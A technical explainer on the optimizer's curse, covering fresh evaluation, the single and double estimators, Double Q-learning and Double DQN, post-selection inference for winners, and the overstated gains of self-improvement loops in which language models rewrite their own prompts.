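Let V₁, …, Vₙ be the estimates the agent uses to choose, and let W₁, …, Wₙ be unbiased estimates from separate evidence, with errors independent of the V's. The agent picks option k by looking only at the V's. For any particular set of V's, k is therefore settled, while the errors in the W's still average zero, so

E[Wₖ | V, μ] = μₖ.

The expected disappointment, averaged over all possible V's, is zero. The fresh errors don't affect which option the agent picks, so the agent can't favour an option because its fresh error happens to be favourable.

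The argument needs no prior and holds however the agent made its choice, even if the V's are biased or the agent examined the leaders more or stopped looking after good news. The conditions apply only to the fresh evidence. The agent has to decide how much of it to collect without looking at the results, and it has to accept Wₖ whatever it turns out to be. An agent that drops its choice after a disappointing Wₖ and tests the runner-up is also using the fresh evidence to choose. This is a particular danger for a program that keeps editing itself and confirms every edit on the same test.

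### What it costs

The agent can't use evidence it sets aside for evaluation to choose an option. Suppose the true values of ten options have a standard deviation of 1, and the agent can run 1,000 simulations. After 100 simulations of one option, the error in the estimate of that option's value also has a standard deviation of 1.

| How the agent uses 1,000 simulations | Average value of the chosen option | Average overestimate | Standard deviation of the final estimate's error |
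|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per option, all for choosing | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| 50 per option for choosing, 50 per option for evaluating | 0.89 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 90 per option for choosing, 100 for evaluating the winner | 1.06 | 0 | 1.00 |

Splitting every option's simulations in half reduces the value of the choice by 0.20, and nine tenths of the half held out for evaluation goes to options the agent has rejected. An agent that can direct its own computations should choose first and then run fresh simulations only on the winner, which reduces the value by only 0.03. A firm with a fixed set of past records can't do this, because its records are already spread across all the options. If splitting them would make its choice too much worse, it needs a correction that works without new data.

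The fresh estimate is unbiased in the classical sense but noisy, with a typical error of 1.00 in the last row. An agent that knows the right prior could instead calculate the winner's posterior mean, with a typical error of 0.73 using only the 900 simulations used for choosing, or 0.59 using all 1,000. Fresh evidence is therefore most useful to an agent that doesn't trust its prior. Simply pooling the winner's old and new simulations would give a steadier estimate but bring back nearly half of the overestimate.

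### The single and double estimators

Sometimes an agent wants to know the value of the best option, μₜ, rather than the value of the option it picked. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt called the two common ways to estimate μₜ the single and the double estimator. The single estimator is the highest V, and the double estimator is Wₖ, the fresh estimate of the option with that V.

The single and double estimators are biased in opposite directions. The highest V is at least Vₜ, which averages μₜ, so the single estimator is on average either too high or exactly right. The double estimator averages E[μₖ], the average value of the chosen option, and no option is worth more than μₜ. It is therefore too low on average whenever the agent might pick an inferior option, and the size of the bias is the agent's expected regret.

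For example, an agent might have one option that succeeds with probability 0.6 and another that succeeds with probability 0.4. It tries each option once and chooses the one that does better, tossing a coin if they tie. It then tries the chosen option once more to evaluate it.

| Choosing trials | Probability | Single estimator | Average of the double estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.24 | 1 | 0.5 |
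| Only the better option succeeds | 0.36 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Only the worse option succeeds | 0.16 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Both fail | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.76 | 0.52 |

The best option is worth 0.60. Measured against that value, the single estimator is too high by 0.16 on average and the double estimator is too low by 0.08. But the agent picks the better option only 60% of the time, so its choice is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. The double estimator's average equals the average value of the agent's choice, while the single estimator's is 0.24 too high.

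The double estimator had more evidence than the single estimator in this comparison. If the agent has two trials of each option and uses all four to choose, the single estimator averages 0.70 and the chosen option is worth 0.53. Holding back half the trials therefore lowers the chosen option's value by only 0.01. The main drawback is noise, because a double estimate based on one fresh trial can only be 0 or 1.

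When all the options are equally good, the double estimator is unbiased, because the agent can't pick an inferior one, but the single estimator is at its most biased.

### Cross-validation

An agent that has split its evidence in two can also reverse the roles, choosing with the second part and evaluating with the first, and then average the two estimates. Cross-validation extends this to K parts. For each part, the agent finds the option that does best on the other K − 1 parts and estimates its value on the part left out. It then averages the K estimates.

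van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proved that cross-validation never overestimates the best option's value on average, provided that the estimates from each part are unbiased. The proof is the same as for the double estimator, since each part is independent of the choice it evaluates. Cross-validation may value several different options along the way, so its result describes how well the agent chooses with part of its evidence. It is not an estimate for the particular option the agent finally picks.

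No estimator of the best option's value is unbiased for every set of true values, even with only two options and normal errors. The average of any reasonable estimator changes smoothly as the true values change, but the maximum has a kink where one option overtakes another, so the two can't match everywhere. To remove the bias, the agent would need to know which side of the kink the true values are on, and so which option is best.

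Fresh evaluation can have the larger bias. Smith and Winkler's example has three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ. If the fresh estimates are as precise as the original ones, the single estimator is too high by 0.51 and the double estimator is too low by 0.27 when Δ is 0.4. When Δ is 1, the single estimator is too high by 0.22 and the double estimator is too low by 0.32. The best option usually has the highest estimate when Δ is 1, but the agent still sometimes picks a worse one, which lowers the average value of its choice.

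van Hasselt compared the methods on simulated advertisements. With 1,000 advertisements that all had a click rate of 50%, each shown to 100 visitors, the highest observed rate exceeded the true rate by more than 15 percentage points on average, while cross-validation was unbiased. He then spread the true click rates between 2% and 5% and divided 300,000 visitors equally among the advertisements. With 30 advertisements, the highest observed rate was the most accurate estimate of the best true rate, and even cross-validation that left out one visitor at a time had a larger bias. With 3,000 advertisements, the highest observed rate was the least accurate.

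He therefore recommends calculating both kinds of estimate and trusting them more when they agree. He advises against averaging them, because the size of each bias depends on the problem.

How an agent should divide its evidence between choosing an option and estimating that option's value depends on its goal. Peer, Tessler and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning*, studied two options whose results are normally distributed with equal variance. They proved that, with more than ten results per option, the double estimator has the lowest mean squared error when the agent uses fewer than half of them for choosing. A few results are enough to identify the better option when the two are far apart, and the choice hardly matters when they are nearly equal. This split minimizes the error in the estimate of the best value, but an agent that will also act on its choice has a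 reason to use more of the results for choosing.

### Q-learning and the maximum

In the examples so far, an overestimate affects one decision. In Q-learning, a program uses its highest estimates to calculate further estimates, so the errors can build up.

The program learns a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. After it takes the action, it receives a reward r and finds itself in a new situation s′. It then moves Q(s, a) part of the way toward the target

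r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The program therefore learns the value of an action now from its own estimates for the situation that follows. It doesn't have to wait to see how everything turns out.

The maximum in the target is a single estimator. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated its bias for n actions of equal value with independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The highest error averages ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), so the target is too high by

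γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

on average. With five actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.06. The program then uses the inflated value to calculate targets for earlier situations, where another maximum inflates it further. If every situation is like this and the errors are new at every update, the overestimate B settles where B = 0.9B + 0.06, which gives 0.6. Errors that never exceed 0.1 have produced an overestimate six times as large.

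Thrun and Schwartz also worked out when this could make learning fail. They considered tasks in which the program gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before that. On a correct path, the values should rise toward the goal, each γ times the next. If γ is close to 1, neighbouring values are so close that a small overestimate can put them in the wrong order. If γ is much lower, the values far from the goal are also hard to tell apart because they are all close to zero. For a 60-step path with five actions to choose from, they expected learning to fail for every γ unless ε was below about 0.0094. This assumes the actions at each step are equally good, which makes the overestimate as large as possible.

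They tested the theory on a simulated robot navigating around an obstacle. Even with the best method, learning failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. In one of the less successful versions, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

### Double Q-learning

van Hasselt's remedy was to build the double estimator into the learning rule. The program keeps two tables of values, Q₁ and Q₂, and repeats these steps:

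1. It takes an action a in situation s, usually one with a high average value in the two tables, and observes the reward r and the new situation s′.
2. It picks one of the tables at random to update.
3. If it picks Q₁, it finds the action a* with the highest value in Q₁ for the situation s′.
4. It moves Q₁(s, a) part of the way toward r + γQ₂(s′, a*).

If it picks Q₂, the tables swap roles. Each experience updates only one table, so a lucky run that makes an action look best in Q₁ does not directly raise its value in Q₂. With enough experience of every action, both tables converge to the correct values under much the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning, so the methods differ in how they behave before convergence.

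In one experiment, a program learned to play roulette. It could place any of 170 bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents per dollar on average, or walk away for a payoff of $0. After 100,000 rounds of updating every action, ordinary Q-learning's estimates for the value of each one-dollar bet were between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule for the size of the updates reduced the estimates to about $9.60. Double Q-learning got close to the true values much faster.

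A second experiment used a small grid, where each step before the goal gave a random reward of −12 or +10. Double Q-learning found much better routes than Q-learning. But after 10,000 steps, its estimate of the starting position's value was not much closer to the truth than Q-learning's, so its better choices did not depend on accurate values.

### Atari games and equal overestimation

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, brought the idea to programs that learn video games from the screen. Their starting point was the deep Q-network, or DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network. DQN calculates its targets with an older copy of the network, which it refreshes every 10,000 steps to keep the targets stable. In their version, Double DQN, the current network picks the action and the older copy values it.

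DQN overestimated its values in all 49 Atari games tested. The games were deterministic, so the errors came from the network's imperfect fit rather than from random rewards. The table gives scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%.

| Test | Summary over 49 games | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes of play | Median | 93.5% | 114.7% |
| Five minutes of play | Mean | 241.1% | 330.3% |
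| Up to 30 minutes, starting from positions in human games | Median | 47.5% | 88.4% |
| Up to 30 minutes, starting from positions in human games | Mean | 122.0% | 273.1% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they are good evidence that overestimation can lead to worse choices, because the two programs differed only in how they calculated the target. In two of the games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell just as its value estimates rose sharply.

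van Hasselt and colleagues also point out that overestimation need not do any harm. If a program overestimates every action by the same amount, their order stays the same and so does its behaviour. DQN played Pong optimally although its values were somewhat too high. The roulette program shows how strict the condition is. It overestimated all the bets by almost exactly the same amount, but it knew that walking away was worth nothing, so it preferred a losing bet to the one action that would have cost it nothing.

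### When underestimates persist

The double estimator's downward bias can also feed back into learning. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two situations and a discount factor of 0.99. In the first situation, a program can stay and earn 1.1 per step, worth 110 in the long run, or move to the second situation and earn 1 per step, worth 100. Every estimate has a random error between −1 and 1.

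If the program already values the first situation at 110, staying looks better by about 10, and the errors are too small to change the choice. If it instead values the situation at 100.16, staying looks better by only about 0.26, and the errors make the program choose wrongly 38% of the time. A program that chooses wrongly that often gets 100.16 on average, so the next double estimate is again 100.16. At 101.16, where the program stays 93% of the time, the next estimate also equals the current one on average, but small deviations from that value tend to grow.

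Ren and colleagues proved that, in their model, every such resting point is the true value of the program's own error-prone choices. The same property makes fresh evaluation unbiased for the chosen option, but here it helps to keep the choices poor, because the program correctly learns the value of its mistaken choices and then uses that value to decide. In practice, random variation may eventually move the program away from such a point, but learning can be slow until then.

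Researchers have therefore looked for estimators between the two extremes. Peer and colleagues divide the evidence into more than two sets, then use one to choose an option and the rest to estimate its value. Their estimator still never overestimates on average, but it has less random error than an even split. Averaged-DQN calculates its targets from the average of several older copies of the network, which reduces the noise before the program takes the maximum. With Maxmin DQN, the designer can adjust the bias in either direction.

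### Evaluations that share errors

Fresh evaluation works only if its errors are independent of the errors that guided the choice. Suppose that, for each option, the errors in V and W are normal with the same standard deviation and a correlation of ρ, and that errors for different options are independent. The expected error in Wᵢ is then ρ times the error in Vᵢ, so

E[Wₖ − μₖ] = ρ · E[Vₖ − μₖ].

If the errors in an option's two evaluations have a correlation ρ of 0.8, the second evaluation removes only a fifth of the overestimate, because most of the first error is repeated in the second. Correlation between the errors of rival options has a different effect and makes the optimizer's curse smaller.

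More computation can make the evaluations less independent, because it reduces their random errors but not the error they share. In the earlier example of a program whose simulations all rely on one evaluation function, the shared error has a standard deviation of 10, and the random error has one of 5 after 100 simulations. For two separate runs of 100 simulations, ρ is therefore 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8. With 400 simulations in each run, the random error's standard deviation falls to 2.5 and ρ rises to 0.94, so the runs agree more closely. But if the program picks the best-looking of three equally good moves, the fresh run overestimates that move by 8.2 on average with 400 simulations, compared with 7.6 with 100.

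Double DQN has a shared model of this kind, because the older copy of the network, which estimates the action's value, was recently identical to the network that picks the action. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated action values in 56 of 57 Atari games. They instead trained two sets of values that learn from each other, as in the original Double Q-learning algorithm, and varied how much of the network the two sets shared.

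| What the two sets of values share | Overall score compared with Double DQN | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the final outputs | 31% higher | Usually too high, but lower than Double DQN in 42 games |
| Only the layers that process the image | 32% higher | Lower again, often too low |
| No layers | 23% higher | Lowest, often too low |

Shared training data also contributed to the overestimation. All three versions drew training examples from a common store of experience, so both sets of values eventually learned from many of the same events. On 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues gave each set its own store, which reduced the overestimation further. Separate stores lowered the scores slightly when the two sets shared most of the network and much more when they shared none of it. The most independent pair had the smallest overestimate but not the best scores, because separate evidence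 leaves each set with less to learn from.

Evaluators can share a blind spot even if they have separate models and data. If two chess programs both ignore slow attacks, they will overvalue the same positions. In Iyengar's study, separate language models often accepted the same wrong answer to a mathematics problem. A firm that hires two analysts has the same problem if both rely on one faulty survey of an oil field. The same is true if the second analyst sees the first one's figure and looks for mistakes only when their results differ.

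An agent can detect an error that two evaluations share by comparing them with results that don't depend on either, such as positions a program has completely solved or the eventual output of wells the firm has already drilled. Comparing the evaluations with each other won't reveal the error, because the error makes them agree. If both evaluations tend to err in the same direction on the same cases, the agent can use those cases to estimate ρ, and therefore how much of the overestimate would remain after a second evaluation.

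## Correcting a winner's estimate without fresh evidence

An agent that has used all its evidence to choose an option and cannot collect more can still correct the winner's estimate without a prior, provided it knows how it made the choice. This is possible because how much a winner tends to have benefited from luck depends on the selection rule. Statisticians call these methods post-selection inference. They give estimates and intervals that remain valid even though the same data were used to choose what to estimate.

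### Conditional inference

In conditional inference, the agent works out how likely the winner's score was, given that it won. Suppose each estimate V has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent picks the highest. It doesn't know the other options' true values, so it treats their scores as fixed. If the runner-up scored R, the winner must have scored above R, and its score has the density

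φ(V − μ)/Φ(μ − R),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the standard normal distribution function. The denominator is the probability that an option worth μ beats R.

The conditional maximum-likelihood estimate is the μ that makes the observed score most probable under this density. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

V = μ + φ(μ − R)/Φ(μ − R).

The right-hand side is the average score of an option worth μ on the occasions when it beats R.

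Suppose the winner scored 2.0. If the runner-up scored 0, the estimate is 1.94, a correction of only 0.06. If the runner-up scored 1.9, the estimate is about −7.9. An option worth far less than the runner-up's score will rarely beat it, and when it does, the margin is usually small. For an option worth −7.9, the average winning margin is 0.1. Such an option would beat 1.9 only about once in 2 × 10²² attempts, but the calculation ignores this because it takes the win as given. An agent with even a rough prior would reject the estimate of −7.9.

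Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, use the same density to construct an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a 95% interval around it. In the close race, the estimate is −4.8 and the interval runs from −34.9 to 3.1. The interval has conditional coverage, which means that

P(the interval contains μₖ | option k wins) ≥ 0.95

for every option k, whatever the true values are. The method is therefore valid even here, but an agent can do little with an interval 38 units wide. A score just above the cutoff is evidence that the winner's true value is low, but it gives little information about how low.

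When the winning margin g is small, the lower end of the interval is about 3.7/g below the runner-up's score. Very small margins are common enough that the average of 1/g is infinite. Kivaranovic and Leeb proved that these intervals have infinite expected length, as Zrnic and Fithian point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024).

### Intervals for every option at once

The agent can instead widen the intervals for all the options until, with 95% probability, every one of them contains its true value. The winner's interval is then safe too, however the agent picked the winner. For n independent estimates with unit normal errors, the half-width c solves

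(2Φ(c) − 1)ⁿ = 0.95.

This gives 2.24 for two options, 2.80 for ten and 4.05 for a thousand, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. With ten equally good options, the ordinary interval contains the winner's true value only 78% of the time. In both races above, the simultaneous interval runs from −0.24 to 4.24.

This steadiness comes with a weaker guarantee. Simultaneous intervals have unconditional coverage, which is an average over all the options that might have won. If one of two options is worth 3 less than the other, it wins less than 2% of the time, and when it does, its simultaneous interval contains its true value only about 74% of the time. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that once a trial has selected drug A, someone who wants to know how well A works needs a guarantee that is conditional on A having won.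 The unconditional guarantee may be enough for someone who wants to know how well the winning treatment works, whichever it is.

Simultaneous intervals also widen as the number of options grows, even if most of the options are far behind. Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction removes much of this extra width. To decide whether a value t belongs in the winner's interval, the agent considers the least favourable set of true values still compatible with the scores, and ignores rivals that are clearly worse under that set. A rival stops affecting the interval's upper end if it trails the winner by more than about twice the half-width, and the lower end if it trails by more than about four times the half-width. If 998 of a thousand options are far enough behind, the half-width falls from 4.05 to about 2.24. The method allows any dependence between the errors, provided the agent can bound how large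 each error is likely to be.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows when the conditional approach can do better than the simultaneous one. Suppose the agent tests whether the winner is worth more than 0 and accepts a 10% risk of a false positive. A score's p-value is the probability that an option worth 0 would score at least that high, which is 0.023 for a score of 2.0. With two options, a simple simultaneous test requires the winner's p-value to be below 0.05. The conditional test requires it to be below a tenth of the runner-up's p-value. That limit is 0.003 if the runner-up scored 1.9, 0.05 if it scored 0, and 0.084 if it scored −1. So the conditional approach can do better only if some rivals tend to score worse than an option worth 0 would.

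### The hybrid

Andrews and colleagues combine the two approaches. The agent first calculates a simultaneous interval at a stricter level, 99.5%. It then repeats the conditional calculation, assuming that the winner's true value lies inside that interval. This second step uses a level of about 95.5%, which keeps the combined risk of error within 5%.

The table compares the methods for a winner at 2.0 when there are two options.

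| Method | Runner-up at 0 | Runner-up at 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional maximum-likelihood estimate | 1.94 | −7.90 |
| Conditional median-unbiased estimate | 1.97 | −4.84 |
| Hybrid estimate | 1.97 | −0.88 |
| Ordinary 95% interval | 0.04 to 3.96 | 0.04 to 3.96 |
| Conditional 95% interval | −0.37 to 3.96 | −34.9 to 3.05 |
| Simultaneous 95% interval | −0.24 to 4.24 | −0.24 to 4.24 |
| Hybrid 95% interval | −0.35 to 3.98 | −1.02 to 3.12 |

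The hybrid interval is never wider than the 99.5% simultaneous interval, so it can't become arbitrarily wide when the top estimates are close. However, it guarantees only unconditional coverage, not conditional coverage. In every setting simulated in *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), hybrid intervals were narrower on average than those from locally simultaneous inference, a forerunner of the zoom correction.

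Andrews and colleagues applied these methods to estimates of how much growing up in promising neighbourhoods of 50 American urban areas raises children's later incomes. For the selected neighbourhoods, the ordinary estimate of the gain averaged 12.25 percentile points, with intervals 1.13 points wide. The hybrid estimate averaged 10.27, with intervals 3.58 points wide. The conditional estimate averaged 8.19, but conditional coverage required intervals 21.46 points wide, six times the width of the hybrid intervals.

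The corrections matter much less when one option is far ahead. JOBSTART, an American experiment with job training for people who had left school early, ran at 13 sites in the 1980s. The San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the other sites showed little effect. When the government copied the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. In simulations based on the experiment, the ordinary estimate for the best of the 13 sites was typically almost $2,000 too high. But San Jose's lead was so large that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. Even after correction, the original result predicted a gain at the new sites, so Andrews and colleagues conclude that the programme really worked less well there. They had to reconstruct the standard errors from incomplete published figures, but moderate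 changes to those errors did not alter the conclusion.

### Choosing with known probabilities

Conditional estimates become extreme because the choice is all or nothing. In the close race, a score of 1.91 would have won but 1.89 would have lost. Bakshi and colleagues soften this boundary by choosing an option at random, with probability proportional to exp(V/T), where V is the option's score and T is a temperature. At a low temperature, the option with the highest score is almost certain to win.

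This helps because, with unit normal errors and a fixed temperature T, the correction to the winner's score can never exceed 1/T. In the close race with T = 0.5, the conditional maximum-likelihood estimate is about 1.1 instead of −7.9. At that temperature, the agent would pick the option scored 1.9 45% of the time, giving up only 0.1 in score. If the runner-up had scored 0 instead, the agent would pick it less than 2% of the time.

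Bakshi and colleagues set the temperature T from the largest loss the agent will accept. If T is q/ln n times the standard deviation of the n scores, the chosen option's score falls short of the highest by at most q standard deviations on average. In their main simulation, the randomized choices were nearly as good as always taking the highest scores. Conditional intervals were about six times as long for always taking the highest scores as for the randomized choices, although both had the stated coverage. The zoom correction had the right coverage on average but not for the particular options selected. An agent gets this protection only if it decides to randomize before it chooses.

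### An estimator for adaptive sampling

All these calculations assume that the agent fixed the number of computations for each option in advance. Nie and colleagues, who proved that favouring promising options biases every estimate downward, also proposed a correction for that case. Their conditional maximum-likelihood estimator takes account of every decision about what to sample. For given true values, the likelihood is the product of

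- the probability density of each result, and
- the probability of each sampling decision, given the results before it,

divided by the total probability that the agent would have made that same sequence of decisions.

A greedy agent makes each decision with probability 0 or 1, which causes the same problem at the boundaries as before. Nie and colleagues therefore add random noise to the scores each time the agent decides what to sample. They use Gumbel noise, which makes the decision probabilities proportional to exp(score/T), as in the scheme above. The divisor is too hard to calculate directly, so they maximize the likelihood approximately, using simulation.

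They tested the estimator on two or five options with 8 to 40 samples in total, using the greedy, ε-greedy and lil'UCB rules. Between 2% and 18% of the original bias remained. The mean squared error fell to 40–99% of its original level, whereas holding out half the samples raised it by 1–35%. With the ε-greedy rule, they also tried weighting each result by one over the probability of having sampled that option. This removes the bias and requires only the probabilities of decisions the agent actually made, but it raised the mean squared error to 2.4–4 times its original level.

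The comparison probably overstates the estimator's benefit, because the noise changes which samples the agent collects. The true values in the two-option test differed by 0.25 and the noise had T = 1, so a greedy agent whose averages differed by that amount would sample the leader only 56% of the time. With 1,000 samples, both options would get hundreds of results, and even plain averages would have little bias. Nie and colleagues report that the estimator removed almost all the bias in this case, but some of that reduction should be attributed to the noise. The noise also diverts computation to worse options, and the method can't correct data already collected without the noise.

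### Subtracting a calculated bias

In many decisions, an agent chooses quantities, such as how much to invest in each of 40 assets. The agent has infinitely many options, but its choice usually changes smoothly with the data. In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) use this smoothness to calculate the bias.

Suppose a firm forecasts demand and pays a cost equal to the squared error of its forecast. It has n past observations with variance σ² and forecasts their average. In expectation, its average cost is σ²(1 − 1/n) on those observations and σ²(1 + 1/n) on new demand, so a firm that relies on the first figure underestimates its cost by 2σ²/n. With 20 observations and a variance of 100, it expects a cost of 95 and incurs 105 on average.

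This happens because each observation pulls the forecast toward itself and so lowers its own cost. The Optimizer's Information Criterion estimates how far each observation moved the decision, multiplies this by the movement's effect on that observation's cost, and sums the results. For the firm's forecast, it adds 2/n times the sample variance to the measured cost, which brings the average to 104.5. The small remaining error shrinks faster than the original bias as data accumulate.

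Cross-validation can correct the same bias, but it requires solving the decision problem again for each part of the data it leaves out, while the criterion requires solving it only once. In a portfolio problem with 40 assets and 100 observations, the measured cost was too low, and the five-fold cross-validation estimate was too high because each decision used only 80 observations. The criterion's estimate was close enough to the true cost to identify the best setting for the method that chose the portfolio.

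The agent must know the cost function and be able to calculate how small changes in the data would change its decision. The criterion is therefore poorly suited to choosing between a few separate projects, where a small change in one score can switch the choice from one project to another.

### Matching the correction to the purpose

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared nine kinds of correction on the three quantities an agent might care about: the chosen option's value, the best option's value and regret. In their main simulation, they divided 20 to 100 people equally between two treatments, whose difference ranged from zero to one standard deviation of an individual result. They ran 20,000 experiments for each setting. They also simulated a commercial website-testing platform with 5,700 visitors and two to ten versions of a page, where 82% of the versions had no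 effect.

The table gives the methods they recommend for reducing average error in the two values, and for reducing regret.

| Difference between treatments | Chosen option's value | Best option's value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Always zero |
| 0.2 or 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction |
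| Website platform | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting or shrinkage | No correction |

Cross-fitting is cross-validation with the data split into two halves. In the bootstrap, the agent draws new data sets at random from its own data, repeats the choice on each, and subtracts the average overestimate. Leaving the estimate uncorrected gave the lowest regret, because regret depends only on which option the agent picks, and the uncorrected method uses all the data to pick it.

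Whether to recommend cross-fitting for moderate differences depends on whether the agent acts on a choice made with all the data or with half of it. Suppose the difference is 0.5 and each treatment has 20 people. If the agent chooses with all the data, the ordinary estimate of the chosen option is too high by 0.036 on average. The cross-fitted estimate is too low by 0.037, because it estimates the value of choices made with half the data, which are wrong more often. Cross-fitting has the smaller error with 10 people per treatment and the larger error with 50.

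The ranking also changes if the agent wants low mean squared error instead of low bias. On the simulated platform, shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error when there were few versions, and the bootstrap did when there were more. For 95% intervals, Berman and colleagues recommend sample splitting when the treatments are equal, and either the hybrid or their own method when the differences are moderate. Their method uses a likelihood that doesn't assume normal errors. With small samples of yes-or-no results, its coverage stayed close to 95%, while the hybrid's fell below.

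### What the agent must know about its own choice

The methods differ in how much the agent must know about its selection rule.

| Method | What the agent must know |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous intervals | Which options it could have picked |
| Conditional and hybrid intervals | The rivals' scores and the exact rule for picking |
| Nie and colleagues' estimator | The probability of every sampling decision, including after results that did not occur |
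| Optimizer's Information Criterion | The cost function and how the decision responds to the data |
| Cross-fitting and the bootstrap | How to run the whole choice again on other data |

To use the estimator of Nie and colleagues, a program must keep a working copy of its rule, including any settings it has since changed, because the divisor in the likelihood depends on what the program would have done if its results had been different. It can easily store its scores, random numbers and decision probabilities, but these aren't enough. A committee that dropped an option because one member had a bad feeling about it can't reconstruct such a rule, and neither can a person who stopped thinking when they got tired.

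Simultaneous intervals require the least record-keeping, since they hold whatever the agent's reason for its final choice. But the agent must still list every option it might have picked, including those it dropped early. It must also account for its earlier decisions about computation. If it stopped when the leading option looked good enough, the error in its estimate no longer follows the usual normal distribution, and widening the intervals only for the number of options isn't enough. They must be wider still, so that they hold at every point when the agent might have stopped.

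## Repeated selection on the same evidence

An agent often improves a plan or program in small steps. It proposes a change, scores the new version on some test items, keeps whichever version scores higher and starts again from there. The overestimates from these choices build up differently depending on whether the agent reuses the same test items or draws fresh ones each round.

The version the agent currently holds is the incumbent, and the new version is a candidate. The agent compares their scores, so

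measured gain = true gain + error in the candidate's score − error in the incumbent's score.

### Reused items and fresh items

If the agent reuses its items, the incumbent keeps the score it won with, including any luck. Suppose the incumbent has a true accuracy of 60% but scored 70%. A candidate with a true accuracy of 65% and average luck scores 65%, so the agent rejects a real improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) calls this effect lock-in. Lock-in is weaker when candidates share the incumbent's luck. If the 65% candidate were a light edit of the incumbent that still got the lucky items right, it would score about 75%, and the agent would accept it.

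Reusing the same items also limits the total overstatement. The measured gains of the accepted changes add up to the final score minus the starting score, so only the errors in those two scores affect the total. With fresh items, the agent scores both versions again each round, and every round can add a new error.

For example, an agent tests one candidate per round for 100 rounds. All versions are equally good, so the true gain is zero, and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. If every round reuses the same items, a candidate has to beat every earlier score, so the agent accepts about four changes and reports a total gain of 2.5. If each round uses fresh items, the agent accepts about 50 changes and reports a total gain of 56.

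An agent's accuracy can fall steadily even when it tests each change on fresh items. If the error in each score has a standard deviation of 4 points and every change lowers accuracy by 2 points, the agent accepts 36% of the changes and measures an average gain of 3.9 points per accepted change. After 20 rounds, it has reported a total gain of about 28 points, but its accuracy has fallen by about 14. Hu and Tang prove that accuracy declines this way whenever all changes are equally harmful and the errors keep the same distribution. The decline is faster when the agent tests more candidates per round and slower when it uses more items. Fresh items don't prevent the decline because the agent uses the same items to choose a change and to measure its gain.

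Hu and Tang compared the two kinds of loop in a small experiment with 64 items and three runs of each kind. The loops with fresh items accepted 33 changes in total, and the loops with reused items accepted 16. But the loops with fresh items gained less true accuracy, 14.4 points compared with 21.3. They also had fewer usable candidates per round, which may explain part of the difference.

### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

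In Hu and Tang's main experiments, a language model starts with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, it is given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new instructions. The loop scores these on n selection items. Under the greedy rule, the best one replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 held-out items.

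The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

Their selection model describes a single round with fresh items. The measured gain of candidate i is

gᵢ + c + ηᵢ,

where gᵢ is its true gain, ηᵢ is its own error and c is an error that all four candidates share because the loop compares them with the same incumbent. The true gains are normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the candidates' own errors are normal with standard deviation s. The shared error doesn't affect which candidate ranks first. With b = τ²/(τ² + s²), the measured gain of the best of four is too high on average by

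1.03(1 − b)√(τ² + s²).

This is the one-round optimizer's curse. Accepting the best candidate only if its measured gain is positive adds to the bias when most changes are harmful. A single candidate that is worse than the incumbent by one standard deviation of the error passes 16% of the time. When it passes, its measured gain exceeds its true gain by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

If c is zero, the best rule for a single round is to accept a candidate only when its measured gain exceeds −ms²/τ². For later rewrites by a 7-billion-parameter model on TREC, Hu and Tang estimated m at −7.2 points and τ at 7.2 points. With an error variance of 0.1 per item, within the range they observed, the threshold is 8.7 points for 16 items and 0.5 points for 256, whereas the greedy rule uses a threshold of zero for both.

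Most of the proposed changes were harmful. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task. With 16 items, the real advantage of a round's best candidate over the round's average was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage.

The model's predictions were right on average for changes that loops accepted in the first round. With 16 items, the measured gains from these changes were too high by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted 9.0. The predictions were much less accurate in individual settings. On Banking77, for example, the measured gains were too high by 12.9 points, and the model predicted 7.0.

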